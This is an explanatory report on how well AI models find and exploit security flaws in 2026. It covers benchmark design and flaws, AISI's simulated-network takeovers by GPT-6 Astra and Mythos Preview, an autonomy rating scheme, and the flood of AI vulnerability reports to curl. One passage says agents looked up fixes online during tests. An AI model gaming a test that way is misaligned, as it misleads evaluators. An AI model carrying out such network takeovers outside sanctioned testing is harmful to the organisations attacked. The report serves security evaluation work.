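In November, AMD disclosed another new side channel, CVE-2026-0004, but The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) does not name the finder. Any of these researchers may have used AI to write code or analyse measurements. No public report up to early December 2026 appears to credit an AI system with finding a new Spectre-type flaw.

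AI agents can already do some of the preparatory work. Makers rarely publish how their processors guess, so researchers must infer it from timing experiments. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among five agents that design an experiment, review it, write the program, fix errors and interpret the results. On the XuanTie C910, a commercial RISC-V processor, the agents answered 81.3% of the test questions correctly on a single attempt. A single agent that did all five tasks, without the system's additional check on evidence, answered 17.5% correctly.

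That check stops the agents from settling for the first plausible explanation. In one task, they had to find out whether a simulated processor was prefetching (loading data before a program accesses it). Reading memory in order took 6.9 processor cycles per step, compared with 15.8 in random order, and without the check the agents took this as proof of prefetching. The check required them to look in the cache for data that the program had never accessed. They found it in only two or three of 200 trials, so they correctly concluded that the processor was not prefetching.

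Lyu and colleagues report no new vulnerability. Their agents also examined a second commercial chip, the SiFive P550, and answered 23 of 26 questions, but there was no answer key to grade them against. The CISPA and KU Leuven team had already demonstrated Spectre attacks on both chips. Another system, *uGen* (2026), generates demonstration programs for processor attacks, which is closer to writing an exploit than to discovering a flaw.

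There is much less evidence that AI can discover side channels than that it can find ordinary software flaws. By early November 2026, outside firms had confirmed about 6,000 software flaws reported by Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's agents had written working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux. The main side-channel discoveries are 39 signals from one study of iOS and a timing leak in OpenSSL.

Far fewer people have pointed AI agents at hardware than at software, so this difference does not reflect ability alone. Arteris adds that models have much less hardware material to learn from, counting 395 million public software repositories on GitHub but fewer than 900 designs in OpenCores, a large archive of open-source hardware. Older automated tools are also an alternative to language models. Osiris, for example, has generated and timed processor instruction sequences since 2021 to find new timing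 channels.

If AI agents begin to find processor flaws in large numbers, repairs will be difficult. Some flaws can be completely fixed only by replacing the chip. Even for the AMD flaws disclosed in November, Google's cloud customers had to install an operating system update and then fully stop and restart their virtual machines. Some major versions of Linux had no update ready when the warning came out.

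## What benchmarks and simulated networks measure

Many comparisons between AI systems in computer security use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software can grade. Testers can run many models on a benchmark under the same conditions, but its designers have to simplify the work to make it gradable, and the score applies only to the simplified version. CyberGym, a popular benchmark built from old flaws in open-source software, shows how much this can matter.

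### What a CyberGym score counts

CyberGym contains 1,507 flaws that developers have already fixed. For each one, the model gets the old version of the program and a written description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that crashes the program. The attempt succeeds if the input crashes the old version but not the patched one, because this suggests that it triggered the flaw the patch removed. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4.6 with a score of 74%.

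Someone looking for a zero-day has no description of the flaw. They have to choose a program, decide which parts to read, and recognise a mistake that nobody has pointed out. In Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, only one of about a thousand runs found the most serious flaw. A CyberGym task starts at roughly the stage that run had reached once the model had found the mistake.

CyberGym also cannot measure false alarms. Every task contains a flaw, so a model isn't penalized for suspecting all code equally. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEC-bench Pro* that the tasks use small programs written for fuzzing, which pass the model's input straight to the code under test. The model therefore doesn't have to work out how an outsider's data could reach the faulty code through the complete program.

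Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the tasks cannot be scored fairly because their descriptions are too vague. If a program has two flaws that fit the description, a model may crash it through the wrong one. The patched version will probably crash too, so the attempt fails even though the model did what the description asked. Epoch AI therefore treats 95% as the highest achievable score, and on that scale Opus 4.6's 74% becomes 78%.

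Epoch AI suspects that even this correction is too small, because the instructions do not make clear that only the described flaw counts. According to Anthropic, leading models crash the program in more than 95% of tasks if any flaw counts. CyberGym therefore no longer reliably distinguishes between the best models.

### Four ways a score can mislead

A model's benchmark score may be inflated if the answers were in its training data. Results on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, suggest how large this effect could be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100%. When OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, the model scored 39.0%, according to noze's commentary on the release, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorization may not explain the whole difference. The designers of the original test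 chose flaws that they knew or strongly suspected would let an attacker run code, and the newer flaws may be harder to exploit.

An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. Lee and colleagues found that agents in their early runs had opened the exact fix for one Linux flaw and downloaded the original program used to trigger another. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of 137 Linux tasks in those runs and 106 when the team repeated the test offline. The team had made the grading stricter for the offline test, so losing internet access accounts for only part of the drop.

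Task materials can also reveal part of the solution. The description in a CyberGym task may name the faulty function, so the model can skip most of the search. SEC-bench, an earlier benchmark, supplied the sanitizer's crash report, which can also name the function. A developer investigating a crash would have that report, unlike someone searching for an unknown flaw.

Automatic graders can accept solutions that trigger the wrong flaw and reject correct ones. Lee and colleagues checked their models' solutions by hand and compared the results with CyberGym's grading rule. The rule would have credited 289 solutions, of which 29 (10%) did not trigger the intended flaw, and rejected 204 of the 464 correct solutions. It would have rejected one solution that triggered the right Linux flaw because the patched version still crashed, due to a closely related mistake that a later update fixed. Browser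 engines and operating systems have many such complications, so the rule's error rates may be lower on CyberGym's simpler programs.

A solution can also pass grading even though it needs rights an attacker may not have. Lee and colleagues at first ran every Linux solution with administrator rights. GPT-5.5 appeared to solve 73 tasks whose flaws an ordinary user can trigger, but 49 of those solutions failed without administrator rights and so would have been useless to an attacker trying to gain them.

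The fourth problem is saturation, when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can't measure further progress. GPT-6 Astra already has the maximum score on the original ExploitBench, so future models can only match it. A perfect score also doesn't mean that a model can break into every target. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on the company's vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

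### Benchmarks designed to be harder to game

CVE-Bench tests models on 40 web applications with known, exploitable flaws. An attack counts if it achieves one of eight results, such as reading protected files or gaining higher privileges, so the grader doesn't have to interpret a crash. OpenAI uses 34 of the applications and withholds the source code and the description of the flaw, which removes most of the hints and puts the model in the position of an outsider attacking a website. But the flaws are public, so a model that identifies the application may be able to reproduce an attack from its training data. With only 34 tasks, one extra success raises the score by about three percentage points.

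ZeroDayBench tests agents on flaws they should not have seen, to keep them from relying on memory. Lee and colleagues note that people had to assemble both this benchmark and CVE-Bench by hand. Replacing tasks whose solutions have become public is therefore slow.

SEC-bench Pro automates this work. Its software collects published flaw reports, and AI agents rebuild the old version of each program. A task enters the benchmark only if the original input still triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the patched one. The benchmark has 344 flaws in V8, SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine) and the Linux kernel. Google had paid more than $1.5 million in rewards for the V8 flaws.

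The agent has 90 minutes to read the code and write an input that triggers the flaw, without using a fuzzer. It doesn't get the original input or an explanation of the flaw. The task names the source files to examine and the types of flaw and error to expect, so the agent has much more information than someone searching for a zero-day.

The grader runs each solution on the old, patched and latest versions. A language model then judges from the results whether the crash came from the intended flaw. It credited 455 solutions, four of them wrongly, and missed 13 correct ones. The researchers corrected these errors by hand.

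| Model | V8, out of 103 | SpiderMonkey, out of 104 | Linux, out of 137 | Share of all 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 46 | 106 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 26 | 72 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 29 | 54 | 31% |
| GLM-5 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1% |

The time limit strongly affects the ranking. Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344 tasks, compared with 14 for GPT-5.5. Among the runs that finished, Opus 4.6 solved 73% and GPT-5.5 solved 60%. The tasks that Opus 4.6 finished were probably among the easier ones, so this does not prove that it would outrank GPT-5.5 with more time. Comparisons between the OpenAI models, Opus 4.6 and the three open-weight models also reflect differences in software, because each of these groups ran in a different agent program.

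OpenAI has since used SEC-bench Pro to test newer models, including GPT-5.6. The newer models probably score higher than GPT-5.5's 58%, because results on similar tests have risen quickly.

The runs also uncovered two zero-days in V8, although the agents were supposed to reproduce old flaws. The grader detected them because the inputs also crashed the latest version. Google paid a $20,000 reward for one, which let an attacker escape the internal barrier V8 uses to contain memory corruption.

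### Testing discovery itself

In June 2026, Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark that measured how well AI finds vulnerabilities in source code. The closest was Anthropic's private test on open-source projects, which mixes discovery with exploitation.

A public test of discovery is hard to build because the grader needs a list of flaws to compare the answers with. Old flaws appear in training data, while new ones stay secret until developers fix them and become less useful for testing soon after publication. Planted flaws avoid these problems but may be easier to find than natural ones. Even a good list is incomplete, so when an agent reports an unlisted flaw, someone has to check whether it is a mistake or a zero-day.

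AI systems still have room to improve on at least two tests published in 2026. The best result on VulnGym's hard cases was about 23%, and in Kim and colleagues' Windows test, seven models together found only a quarter of the flaws that Microsoft later fixed. The Windows test uses machine code, but is otherwise closer to a real search because its agents had no hints. Its list of flaws will become less useful as descriptions of them enter training data, but each month's updates provide new flaws.

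### Combining the scores into one index

Because each benchmark has its own faults and eventually saturates, Epoch AI combined about fifteen of them into a single index. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from all the scores together. Models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared, provided enough of the benchmarks overlap.

Epoch AI corrects for tasks that no model could solve. ExploitGym's designers estimated that only 60% to 70% of its flaws are exploitable even with mitigations off, so Epoch AI set the maximum achievable score at 65%. Mythos Preview's 157 exploits cover 17% of all the flaws, or 27% of those assumed to be exploitable. Epoch AI got similar results with any maximum of 50% or more.

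In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached a level on the index that the trend since early 2025 would have reached around November, about seven months later (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview was therefore probably the stronger model, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Some earlier comparisons had found the two models nearly equal. Epoch AI says this was because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April, and because several of the benchmarks were close to saturation, which hid the difference.

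Most of the tests in the index measure exploitation, and much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, a test on digital contracts that hold cryptocurrency, and simulated networks. The seven-month estimate is therefore good evidence of a jump in writing exploits and carrying out attacks, but weak evidence about finding flaws, which Epoch AI assessed separately.

### From single tasks to whole networks

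An attacker who breaks into a company usually needs more than one exploit. They also have to explore the network, steal passwords, move from one machine to another, and recover when something fails. A cyber range is a simulated network for testing these steps together. The UK institute AISI has tested recent models on three of them.

The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four separate parts, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The agent starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus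 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving near that limit.

Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview at first failed to finish it because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

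| Network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, early version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
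| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

News reports differ on GPT-5.5's result. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 2 successes in 10 attempts, and the report on the later Mythos Preview gives 3 in 10. The difference hardly matters with so few attempts, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%.

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were easier to attack than a well-protected company network. They had no defenders and few defensive tools, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. Their designers had also built in a path for the attacker to find. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

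### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to remove some of these advantages. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the network with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defence recommendations and has no deliberately planted way in.

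AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. One of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median takeover took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429.

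The models had to do original research to succeed. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Constantin says AISI had not seen this behavior before in its ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

The test conditions limit what the result shows about real attacks. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so a member of the public using the same model might get much less help. A setup error also gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended. This probably made the task easier, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so if it had the same extra access, that did not make the network easy to take over.

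The third condition is that Zero Energy had no active defenders. A typical takeover by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than half a day, and a security team might have noticed the intruder and cut it off in that time. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on only 52% of evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws. Evasion, which Zero Energy did not require, may therefore be one of the model's weaker skills.

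Twelve successes in a row show that GPT-6.2 Astra could reliably take over this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do this only about 5% of the time. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they don't show how often the model would succeed on other companies' networks.

### Rating autonomy and correctness

Cyber ranges test whether AI systems can break into networks, and most benchmarks test them on prepared tasks. The November 2026 review by Lbath and colleagues instead rates what AI systems have done on real software. It separates four tasks: finding a vulnerability, proving it is real, writing a patch, and checking the patch. It adapts the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, defining each level of autonomy by how much work remains for a person.

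| Level | What the AI system has done |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing in the task |
| A1 | Advised a person who performed every action |
| A2 | Carried out steps that a person specified |
| A3 | Planned and ran the task, but a person prepared each target or helped when it got stuck |
| A4 | Completed the task on a given target without help |
| A5 | Chose its own targets and worked across many of them for long periods |

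Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the autonomy level. A second scale, from C0 to C3, measures how often those results are correct. At C0, most are wrong, and the autonomy level does not count. At C1, most are right. C2 requires roughly expert precision, or about 90% if nobody has published an expert's rate. C3 requires expert precision on code that specialists and fuzzers have examined for years.

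The table shows the highest ratings by 7 November 2026 that rest on direct evidence from real software.

| Task | Only the builder has access | Selected partners | Anyone can sign up | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a vulnerability | A5, C1 | A4, C3 | A4, C2 | A4, C2 |
| Prove that it is real | A5, C1 | A4, C3 | A4, C2 | A4, C2 |
| Write a patch | A4, C2 | A4, C2 | A4, C1 | A2, C2 |
| Check a patch | A4, C2 | A4, C2 | A4, C1 | A3, C1 |

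The map ranks autonomy ahead of correctness, so systems available only to their builder have a lower C rating for finding flaws than systems available to partners. The A5 rating comes from OpenAI agents that chose outside systems as targets and found unknown flaws in them during an evaluation in July 2026. The C3 rating comes mainly from Mythos Preview. Outside firms had confirmed its most serious findings 90.6% of the time.

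Patching lags behind discovery among publicly available AI systems, and Lbath and colleagues call remediation the least measured part of the map. They think open-weight models can already patch at A4 and C1, but they infer this from benchmarks and related results, so the table shows the lower rating.

The map can also be used to estimate how long a restricted ability stays restricted. Open-weight models reached A4 in discovery about 10 months after the first system at C1, and about 14 months after the first at C2. These figures are upper limits, because each date marks the first documented use on real software, and a model may have had the ability earlier. On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models trailed by about 8 months. The gap can be shorter. The open-weight GLM 5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview reached its partners, and in Anthropic's comparison it developed complete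 exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview.

### What precision leaves out

Lbath and colleagues measure correctness by precision because nobody can list all the flaws a system missed, but this favours cautious systems. The C2 rating for open-weight models in discovery is based on how the August build of DeepSeek V4 Pro performed in Galea Curmi and Wilde's test. GLM-5.3 found more than twice as many flaws in the same program, but its precision of 85% is below the 90% guideline for C2. A defender who has time to review some false reports might reasonably prefer GLM-5.3.

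Ratings can also depend on which reports count as correct. XBOW's system earned the first A4 rating in June 2025 with a precision of 72%. If duplicates of known flaws had not counted as correct, its precision would have been 49%, just below the level at which autonomy counts. Lbath and colleagues acknowledge as another weakness that XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them. Excluding XBOW would move the first A4 rating only to August 2025, so the broader history would change little.

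The map records the best documented result, which may be far better than what a typical user achieves. Developers are also more likely to publish successes than failures. For both reasons, the ratings are a better guide to what is possible than to what usually happens.

### A review scored partly by AI

Lbath and colleagues collected about 53,000 sources, too many to read by hand, so AI agents selected the relevant ones, extracted the evidence and proposed the ratings. Two agents separately scored each combination of task and access, and agreed in 83% of comparisons on whether a system had reached a level. Other agents then argued for higher or lower ratings, and another agent decided which proposals to accept.

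Every rating had to include a quotation from its source, and a script found 99.6% of the quotations word for word in the sources. This rules out most invented evidence, but an agent can quote a sentence accurately and still give a rating that the sentence doesn't support.

Two of the researchers tested the system by scoring the 16 most recent combinations themselves, and agreed with the AI on the autonomy level of only 10. They then wrote down their scoring preferences more precisely and had the agents rescore everything. In a second review, they agreed with the highest level in 15 of the 16 combinations.

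That improvement is encouraging, but the second check was less strict. The researchers produced their own scores in the first check, whereas in the second they reviewed the AI's ratings alongside its sources, and it is easier to accept a plausible rating than to reach the same one independently. They had also adjusted the rules after seeing the first disagreements. A new team that scored the sources without seeing the AI's ratings would give a better estimate of the error rate.

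Agents running Anthropic's Claude models scored the evidence, and a Claude model received one of the highest ratings. The review shows no sign that this biased the result, and confirmations from outside firms support the rating, but scoring the same evidence with another company's model would be a simple check for bias.

The main findings on discovery do not depend heavily on developers' unsupported claims. When Lbath and colleagues kept only results with checkable details or independent confirmation, the first A4 rating for finding flaws again moved from June to August 2025. The evidence on repairs is weaker. The same rule lowered the rating for checking patches with publicly available systems from A4 to A3.

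## What maintainers receive, and what gets fixed

Before anyone fixes a flaw that AI has found, a maintainer has to read the report and decide whether the flaw is real, and this step has become a bottleneck.

### The cost of checking

If a maintainer needs t hours to check a report, and a share p of the reports are real, the maintainer spends t / p hours on average for each real flaw. At two hours per report, that is 40 hours if 5% of the reports are real and 2.2 hours if 90% are.

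Two hours per report may be too low. In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), Stenberg wrote that each report to curl occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each. That makes 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, or 30 to 240 per real vulnerability if 5% of reports are valid. Stenberg works on curl full-time, but some colleagues may have only three hours a week for it, so one bad report can use all their curl time for that week.

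Producing reports costs far less than reviewing them. In slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes per finding, reviewing them would take $128,000 worth of security engineers' time, about 400 times the cost of the scan.

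### How curl's reports changed

curl started a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting genuine flaws, in April 2019. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities. But only about 5% of the reports in the first half of 2025 had turned out to be genuine, and Stenberg classed about 20% as "AI slop". In one example from the slides, the faulty function did not exist, and the reporter's record of the crash was invented. Many of the other invalid reports may also have come from AI, but Stenberg could not tell.

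AI was also producing good reports at the time. AISLE, a company that uses an AI system to find vulnerabilities, reported three of the six that curl fixed in its January 2026 release. AISLE's staff supervised the system and had an incentive to protect their reputation with maintainers, whereas someone banned for a false report could open a new account.

On 26 January 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that curl's bug-bounty payments would stop at the end of the month. curl also left the reporting platform HackerOne. *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) called leaving a mistake, and curl reopened reporting there on 1 March, still without rewards.

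The reports curl received from March were much better, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). In October, *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) described invented reports as "practically gone" since spring. curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all made with some help from AI and typically accurate. Ending the bounty may have discouraged careless reporters, but AI models also improved in early 2026, so curl's experience doesn't show how much each contributed.

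The number of reports rose along with their quality. In May, curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024 (Stenberg 2026, *The pressure*). In late October, it received about ten a day for several days (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). At two hours each, ten reports a day would take 140 hours a week, more than three full-time jobs.

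Good reports also take longer to handle. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that does not exist. For a real flaw, the team has to judge its importance, write a patch, work out which version introduced the flaw and publish an advisory. Stenberg says in his slides that this takes "hours to days per issue". As a larger share of reports proved valid, the team spent less effort finding each real flaw among them, but its total workload still grew.

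On 26 October, curl began handling flaws of low and medium severity in public (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Stenberg hoped that outsiders would help assess the reports and check the fixes, and accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to use the flaws. The project could not ignore minor vulnerabilities, because a finder can appeal to the CVE programme and another organisation will then issue the record.

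Secrecy also protects users less when several people find the same flaw. etn.se's *New problem* reports that maintainers of curl and of HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic among servers, have received reports of the same flaw several days in a row. According to Lbath and colleagues, Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

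### Why precision ranges from 5% to 97%

Lbath and colleagues contrast curl's 5% confirmation rate in 2025 with 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. Part of the difference probably comes from who sends the reports. Anyone hoping for a reward could send curl a report, while wolfSSL published its figure in an October 2026 post about an Anthropic security initiative.

The definition of a correct report can matter just as much. In November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches open-source projects that have signed up. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

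| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

OSS-Scanner's precision was 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting all real bugs. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year.

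Many of curl's recent reports describe combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. Others describe a failure that happens every time, so a programmer would notice it before releasing the application. Such errors can be real but of no use to an attacker. curl had also recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, and the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity. A more lenient project might have confirmed many more of them.

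Earlier searches had probably also left fewer flaws to find in curl, where Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in the spring. In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on the code and reported 22 issues, of which curl treated one as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 12 June 2026.

But by October, AISLE's engineers had spent about a year searching curl with AI tools and had found 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person, according to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026). A short scan of a heavily tested program is therefore weak evidence that few flaws remain. Stenberg credited both the findings and the "team of skilled humans" behind them.

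### Owners who scan their own code

A company that scans its own software avoids many of these problems. Its engineers know which functions an outsider can reach, and they can fix a flaw without first persuading anyone that it exists. They can also stop scanning until they have dealt with the last batch of findings, whereas a volunteer project can't control how many reports strangers send it.

In the best-known case, a single version of Firefox included Mozilla's fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla published its own account of the work in May 2026.

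Lbath and colleagues gave the evidence from Mozilla and Anthropic a C3, their highest grade for correctness, but only an A3 for autonomy, because the agents still needed some human help. They based the rating on details that outsiders can check, such as published fixes, but not on independent confirmation.

Mozilla had good reason to judge the findings carefully, because its own developers had to fix whatever they accepted. But the count of 271 does not show how many flaws remain in Firefox. It also leaves out the cost of the search and the engineers' time, so another company could not use it to estimate what a similar effort would require.

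Google's Chrome and Microsoft show similar increases. Stenberg's slides list 127 security fixes for Chrome in spring 2026, up from 30, and a "near-record" 167 for Microsoft, but not how many of these flaws AI found. "Near-record" also implies that Microsoft had fixed at least as many at once before. Lbath and colleagues compared Microsoft's October 2025 and October 2026 updates, and they list Microsoft, Mozilla and Chrome as vendors that shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own code.

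The pattern extends beyond these three. Between January and October 2026, vendors and open-source projects published 2.8 times as many CVE records for their own software as a year earlier. From 2019 to 2025, that number had never grown more than 1.3-fold in a year. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose only 1.6-fold. Vendors have always had access to their own code, so access alone cannot explain the sudden increase. Lbath and colleagues suggest that code owners have gained the most from AI discovery so far.

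### How many reports lead to a fix

When outsiders find the flaws, the share that maintainers fix varies widely. Lbath and colleagues collected figures for several programmes, some of which predate the use of AI to find flaws.

| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, by October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021, without AI | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days, without AI | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
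| FuzzingBrain, by February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days, 2019 to 2023, without AI | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm, by November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, by November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly, by November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Project Zero is Google's team of human researchers, and OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that fuzzes open-source projects and reports crashes to developers who have signed up. syzbot fuzzes the Linux kernel. FuzzingBrain is an AI system, and Patch the Planet is run by Trail of Bits.

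The lowest shares of fixed reports come from programmes that send them in bulk. Before language models could find many flaws, maintainers fixed about a quarter of syzbot's reports within 90 days. AI therefore did not create the problem, but it lets more people send thousands of reports.

Maintainers had fixed only 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic reported, or about 12%, but that was still nearly eight times as many as they had fixed from Big Sleep's reports.

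The programmes differ in too many ways to show whether maintainers prefer a few carefully chosen reports. One difference is the age of the reports. Big Sleep has been reporting flaws since 2024, while most of Anthropic's programme dates from 2026. Age alone can change the share of flaws fixed. If maintainers fixed every flaw exactly 100 days after learning of it, a programme that had sent its reports evenly over 1,000 days would have 90% fixed, and one that had sent them evenly over the last 200 days would have 50%.

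The targets differ too. A large vendor has paid staff to repair its products, but an open-source project may depend on one volunteer. Maintainers also tend to repair severe flaws first and may never get to minor ones. Some reports are false or duplicates and need no fix. Outside review is only one possible reason that Anthropic's two groups differ by a factor of five.

curl's response to OSS-Scanner shows how much the recipient matters. The 45 reports arrived together on 5 November, and 41 of them identified real problems. By 18 November, the maintainers had dealt with all but eleven. They had asked for the scan, however, and have at least one full-time developer. Stenberg also wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

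### Patches written by AI

A report that comes with a correct patch saves the maintainer work, and maintainers have accepted patches from several AI developers. OpenSSL fixed twelve flaws in January 2026, five of them with patches that AISLE's system proposed and people at both organisations reviewed. By October 2025, Google's agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet.

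One of OSS-Scanner's 45 reports on curl flagged code that was already correct, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. Some of the other patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often the maintainers had to study the long report and write the fix themselves.

Automatic tests catch only some of these errors. The review of DARPA's competition describes wrong patches that passed them. Another language model can review a patch, but in one benchmark cited by Lbath and colleagues, the model's verdict matched a careful human reading only 85% of the time.

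The best published result from real use comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, which writes and checks patches for selected partners. The partners had to undo only 0.53% of its fixes. This is encouraging, but it mainly measures how often someone noticed a patch causing trouble. A patch that stops a crash without removing its cause may cause no trouble until an attacker finds another way to trigger the flaw. An earlier study found that 7% of security fixes were incomplete, but a fair comparison with that figure would require experts to read a sample of the Defense Factory's patches.

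Attackers and researchers look for such mistakes. Stenberg describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who check each new set of curl fixes for omissions or similar flaws nearby. Some curl contributors also appear not to understand the changes their AI agents wrote. In October 2026, curl limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI.

### Twice as many public records

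The CVE catalogue gained 39,638 records between January and October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, 2.3 times as many. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that experts had projected in September that 96,000 records would be added over the whole year. The year's count had nearly reached that by the end of October.

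The increase appears in every type of vulnerability and at about two-thirds of the largest organisations that issue records. But six issuers (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft) account for two-thirds of the increase, so a change in how a few organisations search for flaws or record them can have a large effect on the total.

The flaws are also more severe on average. Issuers or government agencies rated 46% of the scored flaws high or critical in 2025 and 56% between July and October 2026. To account for changes in which organisations issued the records, Lbath and colleagues held the mix of issuers at that of 2025. The share still rose, from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and then 57%. The rise therefore began before 2026 but became steeper that year.

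High- and critical-severity flaws that were at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month between July and October 2026 as in 2025. Most of this increase follows the rise in all records, though old flaws also became a larger share of the flaws with a known age. Outside the Linux kernel, researchers could date only 2% to 3% of the flaws, so these figures may not apply to most software. Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has searched the existing code, but there is no sign of that in the records yet.

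### How much of the rise is due to AI

Only 2,290 of the records from the first ten months of 2026 (about 2.6%) name an AI system as the finder, compared with 268 in all of 2025. These records would account for less than 5% of the increase of 50,111 even if none of the 268 dated from the first ten months of 2025.

The true share is almost certainly higher, because finders rarely have to name their tools. Every recent report to curl involved AI, for example. Yet 24 of curl's code changes credit AISLE's findings to Stanislav Fort by name, so a reader would not know that an AI system had helped. Only 43% of the CVE records for 2026 credit any finder.

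Other evidence also points to AI but doesn't measure its share. The records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. People or groups with no previous credits earned 70% of the credits, compared with 51% in 2025. AI tools could explain both increases by making the work accessible to newcomers, but publicity about AI discoveries could also have encouraged people to look for flaws or ask for credit.

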